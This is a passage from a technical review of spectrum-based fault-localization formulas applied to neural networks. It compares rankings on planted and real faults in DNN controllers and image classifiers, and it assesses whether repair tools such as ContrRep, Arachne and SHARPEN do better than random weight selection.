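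Kulczynski2 would raise a weight's score for this even if the weight were just as active in passing tests. Suppose 40 tests fail and 60 pass, and every test contributes equally. A weight that is always in the top *k* scores (1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.70, while one that is there in half of the failing tests and half of the passing tests scores (0.5 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.45, even though neither weight's activity is associated with failure.

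Two more baselines would settle how much this matters, one ranking the weights by their average forward impact over all tests and the other by their absolute value. If either scored about 0.31, comparing passing and failing tests would be adding little. *TensorMutation* (2026), a study of artificial changes to network weights, similarly advises researchers who compare the effects of such changes to include random changes of the same overall size.

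The number of faulty controllers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. WT#1 has 477 faulty versions, but 454 of them are combinations of the same 23 single faults. The statistical tests treat all 477 as separate observations, so they overstate the statistical significance of the results.

### Do the results apply to real faults?

Research on ordinary programs suggests that results on artificial faults may not carry over to real ones. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, compared seven methods on 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones from the same Java programs. They made the artificial faults by altering the statements that developers had corrected, so both kinds were in the same places. Metallaxis, a method that alters statements and checks whether the test results change, came first on the artificial faults and sixth on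 the real ones.

Pearson and colleagues also rechecked ten published claims that one method was better than another. Seven held up on the artificial faults. None held up on the real faults, where four were reversed and six were not statistically significant. One reason is that a second small edit can often undo an artificial fault exactly, which helps methods that try out small edits. Such an edit can rarely undo a real fault.

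The spectrum-based formulas still worked on real faults. With Ochiai, the first faulty statement was on average 4.1% of the way down the list for real faults and 5.1% for artificial ones. But the order of the methods on artificial faults did not carry over to real ones. For controllers, the equivalent risk is that forward impact beats activation on planted faults but not on real ones, since large planted weights may favour forward impact as reversible edits favoured Metallaxis.

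Some evidence suggests that artificial faults are also easier to find than real ones in neural networks, although it concerns mistakes in how developers set up or train a network, such as an unsuitable loss function. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), the tool Neuralint found 4 of 13 artificial faults but only 3 of 24 real ones. Each network with an artificial fault had just one, while networks with real faults had an average of 2.7.

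Mistakes like these can affect every weight, because training adjusts all of them together. A badly trained controller may therefore have hundreds of slightly unsuitable weights instead of one to five very bad ones. Lyu and colleagues trained six controllers that failed 11% to 47% of their tests. Nobody knows which neurons cause the failures, so the researchers could use these controllers to test repair but not to calculate a detection rate.

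Planting the fault before training ends would be closer to a real case. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes a procedure that puts a fault into a network, then continues training both the faulty network and a clean copy with the same random seeds, so that the other weights can adapt to the fault. The experimenters keep the fault only if the two networks differ by more than chance would explain, and they compare clean networks with different seeds to measure the test's false alarm rate. *TensorMutation* generates weight changes that correspond to particular mistakes, such as a wrong learning rate. Nobody has yet tested whether the patterns it learns from artificial faults apply to real ones.

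Testing with planted faults could also make a ranking look worse than it is. The detection rate counts only the changed weight as correct, but an engineer might fix the controller equally well by adjusting a different one. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) gives an example involving a network's design and training settings rather than individual weights. For one faulty model, a search found 13 alternative fixes that performed at least as well as the known one.

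### Larger networks

The controllers with planted faults have between 18 and 675 weights. Work on larger networks in 2025 and 2026 has mostly used other kinds of score. The closest work is *RepTran*, in which Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) studied real mistakes by a Vision Transformer, an image classifier built from 12 similar blocks. They searched one part of the last block for suspicious weights. That part has 3,072 hidden neurons and about 4.7 million weights.

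Ishimoto and colleagues score neurons by comparing correctly and wrongly classified images, as suspiciousness scores do, but without a threshold or counts. Their score multiplies the neuron's average output on the misclassified images by how much the neuron's variation, alone and together with the other neurons, differs between the two groups. They combine this score with each weight's forward impact and gradient and select the top 472 weights. Adjusting these weights corrected 74.7% of the targeted mistakes on new images, compared with 8.3% for 472 random weights. This is good evidence that the selected weights are useful to change, but it cannot show that they caused the mistakes.

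*A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by its gradient to look for "buggy neurons" in language models that write code. *VoxelSBFL* (2026) does apply spectrum-based scores to large models that control robots, but it scores voxels (small cubes of space) instead of neurons.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined the claim that a small set of neurons can be used to detect when a language model is making up an answer. It studied models with about four billion weights. The detection worked again in two models and on several sets of questions, but more than one set of neurons worked. This suggests that the location of a fault may be ambiguous at this scale, because a high score cannot identify one set of neurons as the source if different sets predict the same mistakes equally well.

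The scoring would also have to change. A list of 20% of the weights has 135 entries for the largest controllers with planted faults, but more than 900,000 for the part of the Vision Transformer that Ishimoto and colleagues repaired. They changed only 0.01% of the weights in that part, so a planted-fault test at that scale would need to count the faults in the first few hundred positions.

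## Which formula ranks neurons best?

Most real program bugs make only one test fail, so the common formulas usually give the same ranking. An image classifier can fail on hundreds of test images, and a controller with a planted fault can fail dozens of tests, so the formulas often rank neurons differently. Researchers have compared up to seven formulas, and none was best in every comparison.

### What the formulas have in common

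A test set has *F* failing inputs and *P* passing ones, and these totals are the same for every neuron. Since *nf* = *F* − *af* and *ns* = *P* − *as*, the counts *af* and *as* determine a neuron's whole hit spectrum. Every formula therefore weighs a neuron's activity on failing inputs against its activity on passing ones.

Four of the formulas depend on just two fractions: the failing share, *af* / *F*, and the Barinel score, *af* / (*af* + *as*).

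- Tarantula ranks neurons by the Barinel score alone.
- Ochiai is the geometric mean of the two fractions.
- Kulczynski2 is their ordinary average.
- Jaccard, *af* / (*F* + *as*), ranks neurons by their harmonic mean, because 1/Jaccard = 1/(failing share) + 1/Barinel − 1.

DStar with an exponent of 1 is the older Kulczynski coefficient. In *A Model for Spectra-based Software Diagnosis*, Naish, Lee and Ramamohanarao compared more than thirty formulas and proved that many fall into groups that always give the same ranking. The Kulczynski coefficient and Jaccard are in the same group of six. DStar with a larger exponent therefore ranks neurons like Jaccard, but with extra weight on *af*.

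The seventh formula, Op2, goes furthest in this direction:

Op2 = *af* − *as* / (*P* + 1)

Since *as* is at most *P*, the fraction is always less than 1. One more failing input therefore outweighs any number of passing ones, and *as* only breaks ties between neurons with the same *af*. DStar ranks neurons in the same order if its exponent is large enough. This may be why Wong and colleagues found that raising the exponent stopped helping beyond a certain point.

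### Three neurons

Suppose a test set has 100 failing and 900 passing inputs. Neuron A is active on all of them. Neuron B is active on 50 failing inputs and 90 passing ones. Neuron C is active on five failing inputs and no passing ones. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *af* | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| *as* | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| Tarantula | 0.50 | 0.83 | **1.00** |
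| Jaccard | 0.10 | **0.26** | 0.05 |
| Ochiai | 0.32 | **0.42** | 0.22 |
| Kulczynski2 | **0.55** | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DStar, exponent 2 | 11.1 | **17.9** | 0.3 |
| DStar, exponent 3 | **1111** | 893 | 1.3 |
| Op2 | **99.0** | 49.9 | 5.0 |

Each neuron ranks first under at least one formula. Three formulas rank A first, even though its activity contains no information about which inputs fail. Whenever C is active, the input fails, but C could help explain only 5% of the failures. B is a compromise between A and C, and DStar ranks it first with an exponent of 2 but not 3.

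Kulczynski2 is the only formula that ranks B last. It takes the ordinary average of the two fractions, which can be high when only one of them is high, as for A (1 and 0.1) and C (0.05 and 1). The geometric and harmonic means drop sharply when either fraction is low.

Another way to compare the formulas is to count how many more passing inputs would have to activate a neuron to cancel the effect of one more failing input. B's Jaccard score is 50 / (100 + 90). If *af* rose to 51, *as* would have to rise to 93.8 to keep the score the same, an increase of 3.8. The table gives the general expression for each formula, where *m* = *af* + *as* is the number of inputs that activate the neuron. Some of these expressions are approximate.

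| Formula | Passing inputs that cancel one failing input | For neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | *as* / *af* | 1.8 |
| Jaccard | (*as* + *F*) / *af* | 3.8 |
| Ochiai | (*as* + *m*) / *af* | 4.6 |
| Kulczynski2 | (*as* + *m*²/*F*) / *af* | 5.7 |
| DStar, exponent *e* | 1 + *e*(*as* + *nf*) / *af* | 6.6 for *e* = 2, 9.4 for *e* = 3 |
| Op2 | *P* + 1 | 901 |

Tarantula gives failures the least weight. The order of the next three formulas depends on how many inputs activate the neuron. If more inputs activate it than there are failures, as with B, Kulczynski2 gives failures the most weight of the three and Jaccard the least. If fewer do, the order reverses.

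### Image classifiers

Eniser and colleagues compared Tarantula, Ochiai and DStar using their altered images, a test that favours formulas that pick influential neurons, faulty or not.

On the MNIST networks, Ochiai was often best. With one neuron on MNIST_1, the altered images had an average loss of 6.19 for Ochiai, 4.03 for DStar and 3.55 for Tarantula. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula was best for most values of *k*, but its lead came from two of the three networks. With 50 neurons, its average loss was 9.59 on CIFAR_2 and 4.67 on CIFAR_3, compared with 3.38 and 0.04 for Ochiai. On CIFAR_1, Ochiai was slightly ahead, at 13.37 to 12.10. The images were changed more under Tarantula, which may explain part of its lead. Eniser and colleagues concluded that they had too little evidence to name a best formula.

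DStar did well on MNIST but badly on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR_3, most of its top-ranked neurons were in early layers. As the three-neuron table shows, DStar with an exponent of 3 favours neurons that are active on almost every input. This may explain the poor result, because early layers may contain many such neurons, which respond to simple features that most photographs share.

This preference gets stronger as a network makes more mistakes. Suppose again that a neuron like A is active on every image of a class, and that one like B is active on half the failures and a tenth of the successes. The next table shows B's DStar score as a percentage of A's, using each network's overall error rate.

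| Network | Images mislabelled | Exponent 3 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 3.4% | 106% | 213% |
| MNIST_3 | 5.0% | 99% | 198% |
| CIFAR_3 | 23.9% | 49% | 97% |
| CIFAR_1 | 29.9% | 40% | 80% |

With an exponent of 3, the two neurons have about the same score on MNIST, but A's score is at least twice B's on CIFAR-10. An exponent of 2 would narrow that gap but not quite close it.

This is only a hypothesis, and it leaves some results unexplained. Ochiai would rank B above A on CIFAR_3, yet with ten neurons it did little better there than random selection. DStar's images also often failed to excite the chosen neurons. On CIFAR-10, they raised the outputs of 65% to 81% of them, depending on *k*, compared with 94% to 96% for Tarantula. DStar's poor results may therefore be partly due to conflicting gradients. Rescoring the same hit spectra with exponents of 1 and 2 takes little compute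 and would test the hypothesis. If it is right, fewer of the top-ranked neurons should then come from early layers.

### The best formula for programs

For programs with a single fault, the mathematical answer is Op2. Naish and colleagues studied a model program with two if-else choices in a row. The first chooses between two correct statements, and the second between a correct statement and a faulty one that sometimes still gives the right result. A formula succeeds if it ranks the faulty statement first, with partial credit for ties. They averaged each formula's success rate over all possible mixtures of passing and failing runs, weighting each mixture equally.

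Their proof that Op2 is optimal for this program rests on two ideas:

1. Every failing test runs the faulty statement. Any statement with *nf* above 0 must therefore be correct and belongs at the bottom of the list.
2. All the remaining statements have *af* = *F*, so only *as* can separate them. Some runs of the faulty statement end in failure, so it tends to have fewer passing runs than a correct statement. The statement with the lowest *as* should therefore come first.

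Naish and colleagues showed that swapping any two neighbouring positions in this order never improves the average. The argument extends to many other programs with one fault. With 100 tests, the success rates on the model program were:

| Op2 | Kulczynski2 | Ochiai | Jaccard | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.8% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 88.6% | 82.2% |

A formula does better the more weight it gives to failures in this case. Results were similar on the Siemens programs and a larger program called Space.

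Op2 is best on average but not in every case. Any formula that ranks one spectrum above another will be wrong whenever the faulty statement has the lower-ranked spectrum and a correct statement has the higher-ranked one. Other formulas are best in a weaker sense. They are maximal, meaning that no other formula does at least as well in every case and better in some. Xie et al. proved in *Theoretical Analysis of GP-Evolved Risk Evaluation Formulas for SBFL* that four formulas produced by genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, are maximal. Some of these four seem to contradict human intuition about what makes code suspicious.

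The proof for Op2 does not apply to neurons because a faulty neuron may be inactive on some failing inputs, which breaks the proof's first step. Suppose neuron X causes 60 of the 100 failures and neuron Y causes the other 40. Each is active on the failures it causes, and X is also active on 30 passing inputs and Y on 20. Neuron A is sound and always active, as before.

| Formula | X | Y | A |
|---|---|---|---|
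| Tarantula | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Ochiai | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Kulczynski2 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DStar, exponent 3 | 3086 | 800 | 1111 |
| Op2 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 99.0 |

Op2 ranks the sound neuron above both faulty ones, while Kulczynski2 and DStar rank the sound neuron above Y. Even with a single faulty neuron, one wrong label in the test set could mislead Op2. If the network classifies an image correctly but the label is wrong, the image counts as a failure. If the faulty neuron is inactive on that image, its *nf* becomes 1 and Op2 ranks it below every neuron that is always active.

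### Opposite results on controllers

Lyu and colleagues compared every pair of formulas on their controllers with planted faults. The results fit the orders below, which include the model program for comparison.

| Test | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Model program | Op2, Kulczynski2, Ochiai, Jaccard, Tarantula |
| SpectAcle (weights) | Kulczynski2, Ochiai, Jaccard, DStar (3), Tarantula |
| Tactical (neurons) | Tarantula, Jaccard, Ochiai, DStar (2), Kulczynski2, DStar (3), Op2 |

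The formulas other than DStar rank in the same order in SpectAcle as in the model program, and in the exact reverse order in Tactical. The model study tested DStar only in the form equivalent to Jaccard. Most of the differences are medium-sized by Lyu and colleagues' standard, but Kulczynski2's lead over Ochiai and Jaccard in SpectAcle is small.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the result for Tactical to Op2 placing almost no emphasis on activity in passing tests, which they say matters in neural networks. For SpectAcle, they suggest that Tarantula places too little emphasis on failures, Ochiai and DStar may place too much, and Kulczynski2 has the right balance. The algebra supports this explanation only for weights that are active fewer times than there are failures. For more active weights, Kulczynski2 places even more emphasis on failures than Ochiai does.

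The number of faults cannot explain the disagreement either. Most controllers in both experiments had several faults, which should favour Tarantula, as in the example with X and Y. But Tarantula did worst in SpectAcle, where controllers had up to five faults each, compared with up to three in Tactical.

A more likely reason is that the two methods define "active" differently. In Tactical, a neuron counts as active if it meets the criterion at any point in a run, and the lowest threshold worked best. Many non-faulty neurons may then be active in nearly every test, like A. Suppose 40 tests fail and 60 pass, and the faulty neuron is active in 30 of each. For this neuron, the last column gives the number of passing tests that cancel one failing test.

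| Formula | Faulty neuron | Always-active neuron | Cancelling passing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | **0.60** | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Jaccard | **0.43** | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Ochiai | 0.61 | **0.63** | 3.0 |
| DStar, exponent 2 | 22.5 | **26.7** | 3.7 |
| Kulczynski2 | 0.63 | **0.70** | 4.0 |
| DStar, exponent 3 | 675 | **1067** | 5.0 |
| Op2 | 29.5 | **39.0** | 61 |

Only Tarantula and Jaccard, the two best formulas in Tactical, rank the faulty neuron first. In the last column, all seven formulas also fall in the order that Lyu and colleagues found. The exact match is partly luck, because the figures change with the neuron, but it fits the idea that the more a formula rewarded constant activity, the worse it did in Tactical.

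SpectAcle has the opposite problem, because it counts single time steps and only *k* weights per layer are active at each one. Some weights may reach the top *k* for just a few steps of one failing run, which makes them like C. Suppose the failing and passing runs each contribute 5,000 steps. A planted weight is in the top *k* for 4,000 failing and 2,000 passing steps, and a sound weight is in it for ten failing steps and no passing ones. Tarantula gives the sound weight 1.00 and the planted one 0.67, while Kulczynski2 gives them 0.50 and 0.73, and Ochiai gives them 0.04 and 0.73. Of the five formulas tested in SpectAcle, only Tarantula ranks the sound weight first.

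The large size of many planted weights may also have helped Kulczynski2 in SpectAcle, and that advantage might disappear with ordinary training faults.

Nobody has tested these explanations directly. The best test would run all seven formulas on the same faulty controllers, once with each definition of "active". A smaller test would use the simpler version of SpectAcle, which counts any weight with a positive forward impact as active. Tarantula should do relatively better in that version, because fewer weights would be active only rarely. Lyu and colleagues have put results for all five formulas online, so the smaller test may require no new experiments.

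The choice of formula does not explain forward impact's advantage over simple activation, because the top-*k* version also did better when Lyu and colleagues pooled the results of all five formulas. However, the detection rates in the previous section may be slightly too high, because they come from the formula that did best on the same controllers.

Kulczynski2's success may not carry over to accurate classifiers, because it also depends on how many tests fail. SpectAcle's faulty controllers failed about half their tests on average. With 50 failing and 50 passing tests, a neuron that is active on half the failures and a tenth of the successes gets a Kulczynski2 score of 0.67, and one that is active only on one failing test gets 0.51. In an average class for MNIST_1, with 34 failures among 1,000 images, the same two kinds of neuron would score 0.32 and 0.51. Kulczynski2 would then rank every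 neuron that was active only on one misread digit above the neuron that was active on half the failures. Ochiai would still rank the more informative neuron first, with scores of 0.27 and 0.17.

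## Does repair work better when it starts from the ranking?

Repair is a more practical test of a ranking than finding planted faults. An engineer changes only the weights that the ranking selects and checks whether the failures disappear. This also works for badly trained networks, where nobody knows which weights are faulty. But a successful repair is evidence for the ranking only if the same effort on other weights would have worked less well.

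### Two trials on controllers

*Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ContrRep, a tool that searches for new values for a given set of weights so that more of a controller's tests pass. It maintains a population of candidate settings, repeatedly combines them and keeps those that do better. In the original experiments, each weight's new value had to be between half and twice its current value.

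Lyu and colleagues then used ContrRep in a trial of Tactical. They ranked the neurons by positive change and Tarantula, and let the search adjust every weight of the top-ranked neurons. In the trial of SpectAcle, they let it adjust the top-ranked weights instead. Each trial included 12 controllers with planted faults, three for each machine. The table shows the percentage of tests that each controller passed before repair.

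| Controller | Tactical: 1, 2 and 3 faults | SpectAcle: 1, 3 and 5 faults |
|---|---|---|
| ACC#2 (cruise control) | 85, 29, 82 | 73, 11, 55 |
| AFC#2 (fuel supply) | 34, 83, 41 | 47, 21, 53 |
| WT#2 (water tank) | 79, 61, 30 | 68, 64, 44 |
| SC#2 (steam condenser) | 82, 12, 17 | 16, 74, 82 |

After repair, all 12 controllers in Tactical's trial passed every test, and so did 11 of the 12 in SpectAcle's. The exception was the fuel controller with five faults, whose pass rate rose from 53% to 82%. Tactical's trial also included the six badly trained controllers described earlier, and their pass rates all rose to 100%.

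The results show that ContrRep can repair these controllers by changing only some of their weights, but not that the ranking helped, because neither trial reports the same repair on randomly chosen neurons or weights.

SpectAcle's trial also started from unusually good lists. For each controller, Lyu and colleagues took the shortest list from any version of SpectAcle that contained every changed weight. An engineer could not do this without already knowing which weights were faulty. Picking the best of several rankings also makes a method look better than it is. If one of 450 weights is faulty, a random ranking puts it at about position 225 on average, but the best of ten independent random rankings puts it at about 41. SpectAcle's versions probably produce similar rankings, so picking the best would improve their results less. Still, the trial tests whether ContrRep can repair a controller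 when its list includes every fault, not whether SpectAcle would supply such a list.

Tactical's trial avoids this problem by using the same criterion and formula for every repair, although Lyu and colleagues had chosen both because they worked best on the same pool of faulty controllers.

SpectAcle's trial used the same 100 tests to produce the ranking, guide the search and measure its success. Tactical's trial also used the share of passing tests to guide the search and report the result, and Lyu and colleagues mention no second set of tests. With 40 candidates and 50 generations, the search could try about 2,000 settings and keep the one that suited those tests best. A score of 100% therefore doesn't show how the controller would do on new tests.

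### Repairing a fault by changing sound weights

A search can sometimes repair a controller without changing the faulty weight. Suppose a controller's output is 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the outputs of two neurons that are equal in every test. When both are 1, the correct output is 5. A planted fault lowers the first weight from 2 to 0.5, so the output falls to 3.5.

A search that can adjust only the second weight, which is sound, can raise it from 3 to 4.5. This returns the output to 5, and every test passes again. If no weight can more than double, a search that can adjust only the faulty weight can raise it only to 1, which brings the output to 4. Changing the sound weight works better on these tests. But on a new test with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the controller repaired this way gives 1.4 instead of the correct 2.6.

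ContrRep's original range also prevents a weight from changing sign, so the search cannot restore a positive weight that a planted fault has made negative. If the later trials kept that range, many of their repairs probably compensated for the faults instead of reversing them.

The results for the condenser controller SC#2 suggest the same. Averaged over the seven formulas, positive change found this controller's changed neurons no more often than random selection did, but ContrRep still repaired all three faulty versions, including one that had passed only 12% of its tests. ContrRep may have succeeded by adjusting neurons that had no planted fault. Alternatively, Tarantula may have done better than the average formula here, or the three lists may have included the right neurons by luck.

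An earlier experiment shows that repair depends only loosely on accurate localization. Lyu and colleagues changed ten weights in each of four controllers. They then gave ContrRep those ten weights, either alone or with two or four unchanged ones. The figures are the percentage of tests passed, averaged over ten runs.

| Controller | Before repair | Faulty weights only | Two sound weights added | Four sound weights added |
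|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 450 weights | 20 | 80.6 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| Cruise control, 1,800 weights | 24 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 73.2 |
| Fuel supply, 450 weights | 52 | 71.6 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| Fuel supply, 675 weights | 35 | 72.9 | 43.8 | 59.6 |

The perfect list gave the best result on only one controller. On the two smallest, making the list less accurate by adding four sound weights raised the pass rate by about 11 points. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a larger search, since they used five candidates for every weight on the list. The search could try 3,500 settings with 14 weights, compared with 2,500 with ten. The extra weights may also have provided more ways to compensate for the faults.

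Repair can also break behavior that worked before, which the pass rate doesn't show. When the search used the perfect list, the repaired version of the larger fuel controller failed 16% of the tests that the faulty version had passed. That figure rose to 36% when the list included four non-faulty weights.

### Comparisons that include random weights

The first version of Arachne did have a random control. In *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) tested it on three image classifiers whose training they had stopped early. In each attempt, Arachne tried to correct one misclassified training image while keeping the right answers on 200 others. They made 30 attempts per network with each way of selecting weights, and counted an attempt as successful only if the network then classified that image and all 200 others correctly.

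Arachne usually selects by both gradient and forward impact. Repair attempts using this selection succeeded 20% of the time on pictures of clothing, 63% on traffic signs and 37% on CIFAR-10. Attempts using gradient alone succeeded 27% of the time on traffic signs and 20% on CIFAR-10. Attempts using random selection never succeeded on any of the three networks.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Arachne and random selection, but the comparison was uneven. The gradient and random methods selected as many weights as there were images to correct, in this case one. The number Arachne selects varies. When Sohn and colleagues gave it five images and 100 candidate weights, it selected between four and six on average. With one image and 20 candidates, it would select three or four if gradient and forward impact were unrelated. The last layer of the traffic-sign network has 176,128 weights,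 and changing one at random would rarely correct an image, so some of Arachne's advantage may come from having more weights to adjust.

SHARPEN, the tool in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, allows a fairer comparison because it repairs the same number of neurons each time. The experiment covered three networks. One had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give a label chosen by an attacker. Another was vulnerable to adversarial images, and the third showed racial bias when predicting incomes. The table shows how much each problem changed after repair.

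| Problem | Top-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Bottom-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the backdoor | −99.1% | −0.5% | −0.1% |
| Success rate of adversarial images | −95.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |
| Racial bias | −90.8% | −36.4% | −16.7% |

Accuracy fell by about 3% or less in every case. For the backdoor and the adversarial images, the experimenters also measured success on images they had not used for the repair. These results are strong evidence that the selection mattered. Adjusting random neurons also removed more than a third of the racial bias, so without that control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the ranking.

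Equal numbers of neurons can have different numbers of weights, though. In an image classifier of the type used here, one filter in the first layer has 27 weights, while one in the last convolutional layer has 4,608. Unless the random neurons came from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, they may have given the search far fewer weights to adjust.

SHARPEN also used information that an engineer usually lacks. To find the neurons behind a backdoor, it compared each neuron's contribution in the infected network with its contribution in a clean version from before the attack. A network that was badly trained from the start has no clean version.

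*Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) also compares selecting neurons by their estimated causal effect on the unwanted behaviour with using random neurons, neurons with large gradients, or all the weights in the network. The causal method removed the backdoors completely, while selection by gradient achieved an improvement of more than 90% on two networks. A simple measure of influence can therefore come close to a more elaborate method, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than random selection.

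None of these experiments tests a spectrum-based score. The closest is the Vision Transformer repair described earlier, where repairing the selected weights also worked much better than repairing random ones. Its score compares right and wrong answers but doesn't use the four counts.

### The missing experiment

The existing tools are enough to test whether a spectrum-based ranking improves repair. For each faulty controller, an experimenter would:

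1. Rank the weights with one version of SpectAcle, chosen in advance, and select the top 45 of 450, for example.
2. Count how many of the selected weights lie in each layer, then draw the same number at random from each of those layers. Repeat the draw many times.
3. Run ContrRep on every set with the same population size and number of generations, and with several random starting points.
4. Measure the repaired controllers on new tests that neither the ranking nor the search has used.

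Matching the layers prevents the ranking from giving better results just because it selects weights in more influential layers. For Tactical, the experimenter would draw whole neurons instead. In these controllers, neurons in the same layer have the same number of incoming weights, so matching by layer would also give each search the same number of values to adjust.

Random sets might also raise every controller to 100%, especially when there is only one fault. The experimenter should therefore record how many settings each search tries before it succeeds, or shorten the lists until some repairs fail. With a single planted fault, about one random set in ten would contain the faulty weight. Comparing those sets with the rest would show how often the search can compensate for a fault it cannot change.

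New tests would be easy to produce, because Lyu and colleagues sampled the original ones uniformly from each machine's range of inputs. But 100 new tests may be too few, because a controller that fails 3% of all possible tests has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. The experimenter should also report how many previously passing tests the repair breaks.

Some evidence suggests that repairs can carry over to new inputs. After Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne five pictures of cats that a network had labelled "dog", the repaired network made that mistake 27.5% less often on the training images and 21.3% less often on the test images, though it got more dogs wrong. In the 2023 version, Sohn and colleagues report that repairs carried over to 61.3% of unseen misbehaviour on average, compared with 10.2% for another repair technique. These figures compare repaired networks with the originals or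 with another tool, so they cannot separate the effects of the selection and the search.

SpectAcle's list might also beat the random sets only because its weights are influential. The experiment should therefore include the baseline suggested earlier for planted faults, which picks the weights with the highest average forward impact over all tests.

The main obstacle is computing time. At the speed of the SpectAcle experiments, trying 2,500 settings on 100 tests each would take about nine days for one set of weights. Running simulations in parallel or stopping a search once it succeeds would shorten the time. The six badly trained controllers would be the best place to start, because their faults came from training.
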